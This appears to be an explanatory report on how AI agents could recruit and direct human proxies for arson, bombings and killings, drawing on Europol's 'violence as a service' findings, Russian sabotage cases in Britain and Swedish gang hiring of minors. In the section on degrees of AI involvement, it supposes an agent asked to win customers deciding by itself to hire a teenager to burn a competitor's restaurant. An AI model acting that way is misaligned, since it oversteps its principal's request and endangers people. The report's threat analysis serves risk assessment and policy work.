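# AI systems recruiting and coordinating human proxies to cause physical harm

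## What a hired proxy is, and what AI could add

A proxy is a person who carries out a harmful act for an instigator who stays at a distance. The instigator may be a state's intelligence service, a gang or a single person with a grudge. People have long paid others to commit violence for them, but the two sides used to need an introduction. Now they often meet on a messaging app or a gaming platform. The proxy gets a task, such as setting a fire or carrying out a shooting, and the promise of a reward. The proxy also takes the risk of arrest, while the instigator may be in another country and may never learn the proxy's name.

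Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls the criminal hiring of proxies "violence as a service". Riehle (2025), in *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service*, describes young people who threaten, assault or kill for a fee on instructions they receive online, which shields the network behind them from the police. States hire strangers in much the same way for sabotage and spying, and some also work through criminals. According to Europol's *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026), criminal networks increasingly act as proxies for "hybrid threat actors" (roughly, states and other groups that try to destabilise a country by means short of war). The networks get money, protection or infrastructure, and their patrons can deny involvement. However, Europol adds that the reported links between such actors and the 731 networks in its dataset are often unclear or poorly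 substantiated.

People do most of this hiring through written messages. AI systems can now write messages too, and some can pay for work. That raises the questions of how far AI could take over the hiring and directing, and whether more people would get hurt if it did.

The stranger's motive varies. The plainest is money. Another is standing among peers, which seems to matter most in the Com networks, loose online groups whose members gain status by posting proof of harm. Most of those members are between 8 and 17, and Europol compares their motives (notoriety, rivalry, rank) to those of people playing online games. Someone who already shares the instigator's cause may act without payment. Others act out of fear. Europol's *The rise of online cult communities dedicated to extremely violent child abuse* (2025) describes groups that find vulnerable young people on ordinary platforms and psychologically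 coerce them into complying.

Some recruits need no persuading. Europol's *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), an assessment of serious and organised crime, reports a supply of young people who are willing to take part in violence and are looking for assignments. An AI system's skill at persuasion would make little difference in recruiting them.

### Four roles and one fire

In August 2025 Europol divided violence as a service into four roles, described in Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts*. The instigator orders and pays for the act, usually from another country. The recruiter approaches people who might carry it out. The enabler arranges logistics, tools, contacts and money. The perpetrator commits the act and is now often a minor with no criminal record.

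In a hypothetical arson, a man living abroad wants a rival's restaurant burned down. He picks the target and provides the money, which makes him the instigator. An acquaintance, the recruiter, finds a seventeen-year-old boy in a group chat. A third person, the enabler, arranges the materials, transport and payment. The boy sets the fire. Police arrest him the next morning, but he can give them little more than a screen name because he has never heard of the man abroad.

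That ignorance is a large part of what the instigator pays for. Europol, quoted in Security Management, says the "fragmented chain makes it harder to track back to the masterminds". Arrests in the first six months of Europol's task force fit this explanation, since only six of the 193 suspects were instigators, according to TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*. But the arrests are weak evidence, because one instigator can order many attacks and there were probably fewer instigators to arrest.

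One person can hold two roles. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) mentions a man in Paris who allegedly instigated preparations for a murder and recruited people for attacks. Several people can also share one role. Europol notes that helpers are sometimes recruited from online group chats for one specific task, such as watching a target, and that this shortens the time needed to set up an attack. It also notes that the people who carry out the violence increasingly know little about the victim or the place, which puts bystanders in danger.

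Europol's four roles include no separate name for the person who stays in touch with the perpetrator after recruitment, assigns the tasks and checks the results. That person is usually called the handler. In the arson, the handler could be the recruiter, the enabler or, if he is careless, the man abroad. This report names the job separately because it consists almost entirely of exchanging messages, so it is the part of the chain that an AI system could most plausibly do.

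### What the proxy knows

The boy in the example knows that he is burning down a restaurant. If he also knows that he is doing it for a gang, he is a knowing proxy. If he believes that a gang wants the fire over a debt, but a foreign intelligence service ordered it, he is a deceived proxy, because he knows the task but is wrong about the employer. The driver who drops him off, thinking that he is giving him a lift to a party, is an unwitting proxy, because he does part of a harmful plan without knowing its purpose.

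The main reason to distinguish these people is that different things would make them refuse. A knowing proxy has to be willing to do harm. A deceived proxy does too, but might have refused if he had known who the employer was; a teenager who would burn a building for a gang may not want to do it for a foreign army. The driver doesn't know he is helping to cause harm, so he has no reason to refuse. Any estimate of how many people would agree to an attack therefore leaves him out. The law also treats him differently.

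Real people will not always fit these categories. Someone who earns a surprising sum for a trivial errand may suspect something and prefer not to ask. Europol says that companies and professionals help criminal networks "knowingly or unknowingly", and describes the professionals' part as a spectrum that includes deliberate collusion, coercion and negligence. Proxies probably fall along a similar spectrum, and a court may have to use a handful of messages to decide where one of them belongs on it.

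### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that its developer trains on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next, and then trains further to answer questions and follow instructions. On its own, it only produces text. Language models are the best-known kind of general-purpose AI, which the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) describes as systems that can do many different tasks, like writing, coding and translating.

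An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send messages, make payments and carry out tasks with many steps. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) describes agents more simply as systems that work on their own to handle tasks for humans. The model writes a line of text that the surrounding program treats as a command, for instance to send an email or open a web page. The program carries out the command and returns the result to the model as text. The model uses the result to pick the next step, and this loop repeats until the task is complete or someone stops it.

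An AI agent of this kind has no body, but it can hire people to act for it. The website *RentAHuman*, which opened in February 2026, is a human-task marketplace, where agents post jobs for people to do in the physical world. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues from this that AI agents are capable of physical crimes, because an agent that hires a person can use that person's abilities, such as driving a car or moving an object. It also notes that responsibility is spread along the chain of command from human user to agent to hired worker, which makes it hard to say who is responsible.

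*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) also argues that a marketplace that software can use directly removes much of the delay in recruiting helpers on the ground. Security planners have long assumed that attackers must find these helpers through slow channels (dark-web forums, encrypted chats, personal contacts), which limits how many attacks are possible. For hired violence, the argument seems only partly right, because recruitment had already become somewhat faster without AI agents. Recruiters were finding helpers in group chats, one task at a time, when Europol wrote its 2025 assessment, nearly a year before *RentAHuman* opened. The argument is stronger for unwitting proxies, whom a marketplace for ordinary errands could supply in large numbers.

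### Assisting, operating, originating

"AI involvement" can mean very different things, and it helps to separate three degrees of it.

An AI system is assisting when it helps a human handler. If the recruiter in the arson does not speak the boy's language and uses a language model to translate each message, the model is assisting. The recruiter still chooses the boy and decides what to tell him.

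The AI is operating when it acts as the handler for a human's aim. In this case, the man abroad tells an agent that he wants the restaurant burned, and the agent finds the boy, gives him instructions, checks the result and pays him. The man still wants the fire, but the boy is the only other person who takes part.

An AI system is originating when it hires people for a harmful aim that no human set. Suppose a restaurant owner asks an agent to bring in more customers, and the agent decides to burn down the competitor and hires the boy to do it. This is originating because the owner asked only for more customers, and nobody asked for a fire.

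Imagining each case without the AI is a quick way to tell the degrees apart. Without the translation, the recruiter would still manage, but more slowly. Without the operating agent, the man abroad would have to find human accomplices or give up. In the restaurant owner's case, nobody would want a fire without the agent.

Public statements about AI and recruitment rarely specify how much AI contributes. Catherine De Bolle, who led Europol until May 2026, said that AI and new technology, along with the number of youngsters on digital platforms, had made a "heaven for criminal networks", as Katersky, Pezenik and colleagues reported for ABC News in *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026). She was well placed to worry about this, but her remark doesn't indicate the extent of AI's role and is consistent with AI only assisting.

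An operating agent could also do the recruiter's work and much of the enabler's, so the instigator would have fewer human accomplices who might talk. But a company that runs the model may hold a record of the whole affair, which no single participant in Europol's chain does. A model that runs on a criminal's own machine leaves no record with any provider, and Europol expects that criminals may increasingly offer one another "dark AI", open-source systems without safeguards.

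### Cases at the edge

A person becomes a proxy when a recruiter answers their offer to help and names a target, or when they take up a reward the recruiter has offered. Someone who reads a stranger's public call to burn restaurants and does it is not a proxy, even if a language model wrote the post, because nobody gave that person a task or waited to hear how it went. Europol writes that children linked to the Com networks commit violence to meet a group's entry requirements, on commission from other members, or because the violence that the network promotes inspired them. Only the first two groups are proxies, and a count that includes children who acted on inspiration alone will make the hiring look more common than it is.

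A chatbot that encourages a user's own plan also falls outside the definition, because the user is acting for himself and not for someone at a distance. Such cases still provide evidence about how far a model's words can move a person who is already leaning towards harm. If the chatbot itself brought up the target and pressed the user to act, the user would be carrying out an aim that was not his own, and the case would be close to originating even if no one was paid.

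A courier who delivers a parcel without knowing what is inside is an unwitting proxy if the delivery is a step in a harmful plan. His ignorance affects his guilt, but the instigator has still used him. He counts as a proxy because the instigator, or someone acting for the instigator, told him to carry out that step. A cashier who sells the fuel for an arson is not a proxy, because the cashier only supplies a product that anyone could buy.

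Someone recruited by a scripted bot, which sends one fixed message to thousands of accounts and answers a few keywords with stock replies, is also a proxy, but no AI is involved. The bot cannot handle questions its author did not foresee, so a human has to step in as soon as the conversation gets going. A police or press account that describes recruitment as "automated" may refer to a bot of this kind. Contacting thousands of strangers was already easy before language models existed, and the laborious part was talking to the ones who replied, so that is where AI could add something.

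### What the evidence has to answer

Susceptibility is how likely a given person is to agree to a harmful task when approached in a given way. If it is very low in the general population but high in a few small groups, finding the right people matters far more than arguing well. Police files can show who agreed, but they seldom show how many others ignored the message, so the rate of agreement usually can't be calculated from them.

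How much AI could increase the number of attacks depends on what limits that number today. If the limit is handlers' time, an agent that can hold a thousand conversations at once would remove it. If the limit is a shortage of weapons, of recruits who go through with the attack, or of people who want attacks carried out, the same agent would change little.

A chokepoint is a step that most recruitment must pass through and that someone can monitor or block. Messaging platforms, model providers and payment services are the obvious candidates. Police have already met with Google, Meta, TikTok and Snapchat (Euronews, 2026). Europol argues that criminal services shared by many networks are a weakness as well as a strength, because shutting down one provider hurts all its customers. An AI agent that worked for many instigators would have the same weakness if it ran on a service someone could switch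 off.

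## Saboteurs hired online by states

### From officers to disposable agents

Before 2022, Russia's own intelligence officers carried out most of its covert attacks in Europe. Many of them worked at embassies under diplomatic cover, which gave them a reason to be in the country and protected them from prosecution. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled about half of these officers. According to figures from the risk firm Dragonfly, cited by Cole (2026) in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*, Russian officers carried out 64% of recorded incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024.

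Most of the people who replaced those expelled are disposable agents, untrained proxies whom a handler hires online for one or a few tasks and whose arrest does the instigator little harm. Western officials told the Financial Times that the expulsions forced the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and the FSB, its main security service, to make this change. The two agencies gave much of the recruiting to former employees of Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, who had signed up soldiers in poor Russian regions. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* summarises these interviews, in which officials called the recruiters an "effective — if crude" tool.

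The expulsions left Russia short of officers, but they are probably only part of the explanation. The war also gave Russia a reason to want more attacks, especially on companies and railways that supply Ukraine. Russia may also have copied the method from Ukraine. *Behind the lines* (2025), by ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence around the world, treats hiring local strangers for sabotage as a Ukrainian invention that Russian services adopted.

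Hiring saboteurs online mainly lets Russia carry out more attacks and deny involvement. A handler can direct people in several countries without leaving home, and pays them little. The attacks also take up police and military time. In November 2025, explosives went off under a freight train in eastern Poland. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, but Poland deployed 10,000 troops to protect its infrastructure, Daily Sabah reported.

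In return, Russia gives up skill and secrecy. The Financial Times found that security services had thwarted more plots than the recruits had completed. A public dataset from two research organisations, ICCT in The Hague and GLOBSEC in Bratislava, seems to show the opposite. Of its first 110 incidents, 89 succeeded and 21 failed, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. Both could be right, because a fire usually makes the news, while a security service that stops a plot early may tell nobody. Public data therefore probably make disposable agents look more competent than they are.

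Even the successful attacks have achieved little for Moscow. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, concluded in November 2026 that sabotage had not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine. European defence spending rose by about 12% in 2024 and again in 2025, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026).

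### Dylan Earl and the East London warehouse

Dylan Earl was a drug dealer from Leicestershire who spent much of his time online. In June 2023 he joined a pro-Russian channel on the messaging app Telegram, and he was soon in touch with two accounts, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. The judge's remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) describe both as Wagner accounts. Nothing in the remarks suggests that Privet Bot was automated, despite its name, and whoever wrote its messages apparently noticed when Earl was boasting.

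According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation*, Earl contacted Wagner and offered to carry out missions. The first he completed, when he was 20, was a fire at a warehouse in Leyton, East London, where two companies handled deliveries to Ukraine, including Starlink satellite equipment.

Earl never went to the warehouse. He offered the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves, who recruited his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver through his mother. Late on 20 March 2024, Rose lit the fire while Mensah streamed it live to Earl. The prosecution accepted that Reeves and the three men at the scene did not know why anyone wanted the warehouse burned. A jury acquitted the driver.

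A lorry driver parked beside the building tried to put the fire out. Sixty firefighters fought it, and the emergency services evacuated nearby flats. Nobody was hurt. The Central Criminal Court put the total damage at about £1.3 million.

Earl was supposed to get £9,000 for the fire, but his handler paid him less because he had gone ahead early without approval, according to the BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK*. Earl told a psychiatrist he received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Reeves said he was due £8,000, and Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000. Earl's fee could not have covered these sums, so either someone in the chain promised money that did not exist or some of these accounts are false. LBC reported that the men who set the fire never got the money they had been promised.

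Even so, the handlers next directed Earl to a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair, central London, both owned by Yevgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian businessman who had criticised President Vladimir Putin. Earl arranged for someone to film the premises, and he and Reeves discussed kidnapping him. Reeves now knew that Wagner was behind the requests, but he asked Mensah to help again. Earl was also looking for someone to burn a warehouse in the Czech Republic. Police arrested him on 10 April 2024, three weeks after the Leyton fire.

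In October 2025 a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison and Reeves to 12. Mensah, Rose and Asmena got between seven and nine years for the fire. Another contact, Ashton Evans, got nine years for drug dealing and for failing to report what he knew. Earl and Reeves were the first people convicted under the National Security Act 2023, a British law against hostile activity by foreign states.

The judge found that Wagner had commissioned the fire, and Earl admitted preparing the Mayfair attacks for a foreign power. But no court has named the people behind Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. Earl denied a further charge of assisting a foreign intelligence service, and the court left it on file, so no jury decided it.

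It is also unclear how much Earl believed in the cause. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) classes his group among the "believers", people who act from pro-Kremlin conviction. The judge, who had seen the messages, thought his political statements might have been role play and concluded that his main motive was greed.

### Roman Lavrynovych and "El Money"

In the second British case, a Russian-speaking Telegram user recruited Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian living in London. Lavrynovych had no criminal record, sometimes could not afford enough food, and wanted money for his father's medical treatment. He saved the recruiter in his phone as "EL Money", and the court learned almost nothing about this handler. Burrows (2026), in *A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer*, reports for the Associated Press that El Money first paid him to put up anti-Islam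 posters and graffiti in Muslim neighbourhoods. El Money then offered him larger sums to set fires.

The first target was a car in north London that had once belonged to Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, as the judge explained in the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026). Lavrynovych did not ask whose car it was. A friend, Stanislav Carpiuc, had put him in touch with a helper, Petro Pochynok, who did not know what the job was. In the early hours of 8 May 2025, Lavrynovych set the car alight and gave Pochynok his phone to film it. Pochynok filmed for two seconds, realised what was happening, put the phone down and ran away.

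Pochynok had agreed to go out at night to help a stranger with something, but he refused as soon as he understood what it was. A plan that relies on unwitting proxies can fail when they realize what they are part of.

El Money wanted proof before paying, and the video was short, so he sent Lavrynovych back the next day to film more. The car had gone, and Lavrynovych got nothing. He accepted two more jobs anyway. On 11 May he set fire to the front door of a house, and an occupant had to escape onto the roof. The following night he did the same at a house that Starmer owned and had rented to his sister-in-law. She was inside with her family, including her nine-year-old daughter. The fire brigade arrived quickly and nobody was injured.

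El Money complained to Lavrynovych that no newspaper had mentioned the last fire, and again promised to pay him. Police arrested Lavrynovych soon afterwards, and he never received the money.

In June 2026 a jury convicted Lavrynovych and Carpiuc of conspiracy to commit arson. The judge sentenced Lavrynovych to seven years and Carpiuc to two. Carpiuc had helped with recruitment and tried to collect the payment. The judge called Lavrynovych "a useful idiot" and accepted that he was immature and had a low level of intellectual functioning, but found that he had been utterly reckless about the people asleep in the houses. Lavrynovych told the court that El Money had threatened him, so money may not have been his only reason for continuing.

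El Money did almost all of his known work by sending messages. He supplied the addresses, gave instructions, checked the videos and kept promising payment. An AI agent might be able to do the same work, although nothing in the judge's remarks suggests that one was involved here.

### What investigators can prove

The judge told the jury not to speculate about El Money because the court knew very little about him or the group using that name. Prosecutors brought no charges under the National Security Act, so they presented no evidence of a link to Moscow. At sentencing, the judge said only that Lavrynovych had served "some unknown cause".

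Dominic Murphy, a retired police officer who oversaw the initial investigation, told Burrows that El Money was probably in Russia and that his methods closely resembled those of Russian intelligence. Helen Flanagan, the current head of counterterrorism policing in London, said that police had no evidence of a state-backed plot. She was referring to evidence police had gathered, not classified intelligence, so the two statements are compatible. Murphy pointed out that the government often cannot show intelligence to a jury without revealing how it was obtained.

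Similar methods are fairly weak evidence of state involvement by themselves, because criminal gangs also hire young strangers through messaging apps and would share many of the same habits. The targets are better evidence, since a gang would have little reason to pay for anti-Islam posters and then burn three properties connected with the prime minister, whereas a hostile state might want both.

When the Associated Press asked Vladimir Putin in June 2026 whether Russia was waging a covert war on the West, he brushed the question off and asked what anyone had proved. In September, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov rejected the accusation. The Earl case is a partial answer to Putin's question, because an English judge found that a group under the control of the Russian leadership had paid for a fire in London. Most incidents never lead to a court finding. German authorities recorded 320 suspected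 sabotage attempts in 2025, and ICCT notes that they rarely identify the perpetrators.

Arrest rates also vary widely between countries. According to Dragonfly's figures, the three Baltic states made 89 arrests across 100 incidents between January 2022 and August 2026. Germany, France and the United Kingdom together made 69 across 210, and Finland and Bulgaria made none, despite 24 incidents each. Part of the difference reflects the type of incident, since drone flights and cyberattacks have not led to arrests. But some countries also pursue suspects more actively, which will give them better evidence about who hired whom.

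### Why the counts differ

All published totals of attacks linked to Russia depend on what the counters consider an attack and how sure they want to be that Russia was responsible. Flannery and Lopez Garrido (2026), in *Tracking the hybrid threats linked to Russia across Europe*, note that "hybrid threat" has no single agreed definition. One of the narrowest counts, in *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* by the Washington think tank CSIS, rises from a handful of attacks in 2022 to 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. An earlier count by ACLED is much broader and includes suspicious drone flights.

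| Who counted | Period | Incidents | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2023 and 2024 | 12, then 34 | Sabotage and attempted sabotage |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 | Physical acts and plots attributed to Russia, from bombings to graffiti |
| Associated Press, in Burrows | February 2022 to June 2026 | At least 192 | Arson, attempted assassinations and cyberattacks, among others |
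| ACLED | January 2022 to April 2025 | 190 | Suspected activity, including 59 drone overflights |
| Dragonfly, in Cole | Start of the war to August 2026 | More than 800 | Anything "potentially linked" to Russia, including stray drones |

The ICCT and GLOBSEC total is the most useful for estimating how many attacks hired proxies carry out, because the two organizations also traced the people involved. They identified 172 perpetrators, about 95% of whom had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. The Dragonfly total is much less useful for this purpose because more than a third of the incidents in its latest figures are stray military drones from the war in Ukraine, which don't involve hired proxies.

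Recent totals are also too low. ICCT and GLOBSEC started with 110 incidents and added 41 by February 2026, but only 12 of those came from continued monitoring of the second half of 2025 and early 2026. The other 29 were earlier incidents that had since come to light, often because an investigation had finished.

That delay makes any apparent decline hard to interpret. Seth Jones of CSIS counted only four acts of sabotage or attempted sabotage in the first half of 2025, according to Small Wars Journal (2025), and IISS also reported a decline that year. ICCT and GLOBSEC have since found eight incidents from early 2025 that they had missed. Sabotage may still have fallen after 2024, when IISS had recorded almost four times as many operations as in 2023 (bne IntelliNews, *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says*, 2026), but any drop was probably smaller than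 it looked at the time.

Sabotage incidents linked to Russian intelligence rose again, by 16%, in the year to September 2026, according to the latest IISS figures, reported by The Insider. Arson attacks doubled from seven to 14, and incidents with explosives rose from four to 11.

The 14 arsons made up 16% of all recorded incidents, which implies a total of about 90. A year earlier, seven arsons made up 7%, which implies about 100. The total therefore seems to have fallen slightly while sabotage increased, which fits the institute's statement that Russian intelligence activity as a whole had declined. Russia may be doing somewhat less in Europe, with a larger share of it dangerous.

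### The campaigns inside Ukraine and Russia

Russia and Ukraine both hire strangers on each other's territory, and there are more cases there than in the rest of Europe. ACLED has recorded around 400 sabotage incidents in the parts of Ukraine that Russia does not occupy. Locals recruited by Russian services committed about two-thirds of them, mostly for money, and such attempts have become much more common since mid-2024. The usual task is to set fire to an easily identified target, such as a military vehicle.

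Some recruits have died carrying out their tasks. In February 2025 a 42-year-old woman walked up to a group of soldiers in Mykolaiv and put down a bag. Her handler had told her she was delivering money, but the bag contained a bomb, which Russian intelligence detonated remotely, killing her and three soldiers. Teenagers aged 14 to 17 had built it on instructions from their own handlers, according to New Lines Magazine's *Russia's New Weapon*.

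The following month, an explosion near the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk killed a 17-year-old and severely injured his 15-year-old friend. Unlike the woman in Mykolaiv, the two knew that they were taking part in an attack. They had agreed to make and plant the bomb, but did not know that their handlers could set it off while they were still holding it. Bombs also killed a 21-year-old man at a military enlistment office in Rivne and another man at a recruitment centre in Kamianets-Podilskyi in the first week of February.

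Most of what is known about these deaths comes from Ukrainian police and the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU). ACLED provides little independent confirmation, since most of the Ukrainian sabotage reports it records repeat statements by the same two bodies. They could hardly have invented an explosion outside a café, but their claims about what a dead courier believed was in her bag are harder to verify. The same caution applies to the share of recruits who are minors. Liubov Tsybulska, a Ukrainian specialist in Russian hybrid warfare, told New Lines Magazine that there had been hundreds of such incidents and that nearly a fifth involved children.

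Russia accuses Ukraine of doing the same. In July 2026 the FSB announced that it had detained 46 people aged between 12 and 22 in 16 regions over the previous year. According to Meduza's *FSB says Ukrainian intelligence is recruiting Russians for sabotage*, they had all used the same dating bot on Telegram. Russian investigators claimed that Ukrainian agents had befriended and deceived teenagers through the bot, then pressured them into arson and attacks on police officers.

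About 60% of the more than 1,200 sabotage events in ACLED's study took place in Russia. A wave of about 40 arson attacks hit Russian enlistment offices in 2023, and phone or online recruiters were involved in roughly half of them. More than 50 further incidents followed in late December 2024, many of them at banks and cash machines. Most of the perpetrators in that second wave were older people who had been tricked.

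People are recruiting Russians remotely to commit sabotage, and ACLED considers some of the recruiters pro-Ukrainian. It is less clear who ran any particular operation. Some recruiters in the 2023 wave swindled people out of their savings, which ordinary fraudsters might also do. The data do not confirm the FSB's claim about the dating bot, and the FSB has its own reasons for making it. In the same announcement, it accused Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, of enabling terrorism, and Russian authorities had been moving to restrict foreign messaging apps at the time.

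### Iran

Iran has also recruited Israelis online and used criminals and teenagers for attacks in Europe. Russia and Iran have long relied on proxies, but the Irish Times' *Teenagers enlisted as agents of mayhem by Russia and Iran* (2026) describes the use of minors as new.

Iran's best-known criminal partner in Europe is Foxtrot, a network based in Sweden. ICCT suggests that Russia may have subcontracted some of its Scandinavian operations to Iran, which could have used Foxtrot to win favour with Moscow. This suggestion is based on ICCT and GLOBSEC finding surprisingly few Russian incidents in Scandinavia, although the region's countries strongly support Ukraine. That evidence is thin, because ACLED ranked Norway second in Europe for suspected Russian activity, with 19 incidents, and counted 10 in Sweden. Part of the apparent gap may therefore come from what ICCT and GLOBSEC chose to count.

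Readers can easily mistake a suspicion of state involvement for an attribution. In March 2026 an arson attack in Golders Green, north London, destroyed or damaged volunteer ambulances run by a Jewish organisation. The Irish Times illustrated its article on Russian and Iranian recruitment with a photograph of the scene. A reader could easily infer that Iran ordered the attack, but the caption calls the fire antisemitic without attributing it to any state.

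### The move to professional networks

In May 2026 Poland's Internal Security Agency, the ABW, reported that in 2023 Russian services had mainly used one-time agents found online. In 2024 and 2025, it said, they put more effort into "complex sabotage cells" that drew on organised crime (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells*). The ABW said the Russians preferred people with relevant experience, such as former soldiers, police officers and Wagner mercenaries, and had increased training inside Russia.

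The agency opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as in the whole period from 1991 to 2023.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Three Ukrainians carried out the explosions on the Polish railway in November 2025, entering the country for the attack and leaving for Belarus immediately afterwards. One of them reportedly had a longer relationship with Russian intelligence and had taken part in an earlier failed bombing. In October 2026 Turkey detained 85 gang members in connection with an arson attack on a Starlink station in Poland. Poland blames the attack on Russian intelligence, and Lithuanian police have linked the same group to similar fires in three EU countries.

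But the IISS paper of November 2026 still describes unskilled proxies, often criminals or vulnerable people recruited online, as by far the largest group in Russian operations. Semi-skilled proxies who can use explosives are a second, growing group, and Russian officers carry out the most difficult operations themselves. Poland is also one of Russia's main targets, so the ABW may be seeing more of the professional cells than other countries' agencies do. It seems most likely that Russia has added better-trained proxies while continuing to use unskilled ones.

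If Russia is paying for experienced people because beginners kept failing, an AI agent that recruited more beginners would not solve that problem. It could still increase the number of simple attacks, such as the three fires in north London, which required only one inexperienced young man and somebody to send him messages.

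## Violence hired online by criminal groups

### From Sweden to the rest of Europe

Gangs that hire young strangers mostly want to hurt other gangs. According to TechRadar, Europol says the practice began in Sweden and spread across Europe. Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews, in *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests*, that Swedish gangs have increasingly recruited children below the age of criminal responsibility.

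Many of the attacks have taken place in Denmark. *Teenagers Hired as Hitmen in Nordic Gang Wars* (2025), from the investigative journalism network OCCRP, mentions at least 25 violent acts there "since April" with links to Swedish networks. The article was published in June 2025 but does not specify which year's April it means, so a reliable rate can't be calculated from the figure.

Some later cases crossed borders. Police arrested a Dutch man on suspicion of driving the getaway car for two minors who allegedly caused a string of explosions in Germany in July and August 2025. In January 2026, police in Sweden arrested a minor over a shooting outside a prison in the Dutch city of Alphen aan den Rijn. Both cases appear in Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests* (2026).

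The organisers, too, include people from outside Sweden. In April 2026 Europol publicised three fugitives, two from Sweden and one from Germany. *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Europol suspects the German of directing killings in Germany while living abroad. John Cohen, a former head of intelligence at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Katersky and colleagues that the same thing is already happening in the United States.

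### Why gangs hire strangers and children

A gang member who shoots a rival may be recognised and could name others if police arrest him, whereas a stranger hired through an app knows almost nobody in the gang.

The law helps to explain why gangs want children rather than adult strangers, who would give them the same protection. In April 2026 Swedish prosecutors still could not charge anyone under 15, and social services dealt with those children instead. Older minors get lighter penalties than adults. This probably benefits gang leaders only indirectly, since they would not serve the sentence in any case. A boy who risks less may accept a job that an adult would refuse, and prosecutors have less to offer him in return for talking.

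Catherine De Bolle, the former head of Europol, called this use of children "a cheap build-your-own contract killer scheme". Children are also easy to replace. A gang loses experience and trust that took time to build when police arrest someone who has worked for it for years, but if they arrest a fourteen-year-old whom a recruiter met last week, the recruiter can look for another.

Europol says gangs have offered children as young as 13 up to €20,000 for shootings, bombings and arson. That is nearly twice what Dylan Earl's handler promised him for the Leyton warehouse fire. Recruits may not receive the money they are offered, as the Leyton case showed.

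Europol also says that more than 70% of criminal markets now involve minors. This figure includes any market in which minors appear at all, so it does not measure the share of crimes they commit.

### A killing in Stockholm

On a Sunday evening in March 2025, a 16-year-old called Rio left a gym in Stockholm with some friends. Just after nine o'clock, a hooded stranger came up behind them and opened fire. He killed Rio and shot another teenager in the thigh.

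Swedish investigators told Katersky and colleagues that the gunman was another teenage boy who had been recruited to kill. Rio's mother, Anneli Berg, wanted to know why he had chosen her son. Detectives told her there was nothing more to know and Rio had been in the wrong place at the wrong time.

Europol had already warned that hired attackers know less and less about their victims, which endangers bystanders. An established gang member might have recognised the people he was supposed to shoot, but a recruit from outside has to rely on what he has been told, and whoever hired him is not there to correct a mistake.

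On 1 August 2026, police in Sitges, near Barcelona, arrested a suspected organiser, a 21-year-old Swede whom Europol had put on its most-wanted website in May. Police suspect him of involvement in around 20 serious violent offences, including murders and attempted murders of people in rival groups. According to an October 2026 Europol announcement, printed in Albanian Daily News' *Ordering Violence from Abroad* (2026), he coordinated attacks, trained young recruits to kill with guns and explosives, and supplied the weapons.

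If the allegations are true, he did much more than send messages, unlike "El Money" in the London arson case. An AI agent could explain things to a recruit but would still need somebody to obtain a gun and hand it over.

### Taskforce GRIMM

Europol set up a taskforce called GRIMM at the end of April 2025. Sweden leads it, and Riehle reported that the other founding members were Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. Iceland, Spain and the United Kingdom joined later.

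In its first six months the taskforce made 193 arrests. Europol classed 84 of the suspects as recruiters, 63 as perpetrators, 40 as enablers and six as instigators. After a year the total had reached 280, and investigators had identified 1,417 people and more than 14,000 online accounts linked to violence as a service. By June 2026 investigators had made nearly 300 arrests and identified more than 1,500 people. Most of the people identified were suspects and their associates, so that figure is not a count of attackers.

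Arrests fell from 193 in the first six months to 87 in the next six. The drop doesn't necessarily mean there was less violence, because the taskforce may have begun with suspects national police already knew and then moved on to harder cases. Europol had said it would put more effort into pursuing enablers and criminal service providers.

The six-month figures include more than ten perpetrators for every instigator. This ratio can't show whether the police are catching the children but missing the people who pay them, because nobody knows how many attacks each instigator ordered. If each ordered one, and each attack had one perpetrator, then 57 instigators were still free. If each ordered about ten, the police may have caught nearly all the instigators behind these 63 perpetrators. The suspect in Sitges makes the second possibility more plausible, since the police link him to around 20 offences,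 but he was a priority target, and most instigators are probably less active.

The 63 perpetrators include people who were only planning violence, according to a report by The Register quoted in Slashdot's *193 Cybercrims Arrested, Accused of Plotting 'Violence-As-a-Service'*, so the figure is not a count of completed attacks. It may also leave out children too young to be prosecuted and attackers whom local police caught without the taskforce's help.

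More surprisingly, GRIMM arrested more recruiters than perpetrators, which might mean that finding a willing attacker takes more people than carrying out the attack. If so, software that did the recruiting would save gangs a lot of labour. However, the taskforce concentrates on recruitment, so it would find many recruiters even if they were a small part of the business. Some of those recruiters may also have done very little recruiting. In the Leyton case, three men in a row each brought in a friend or contact, and police could reasonably call each of them a recruiter.

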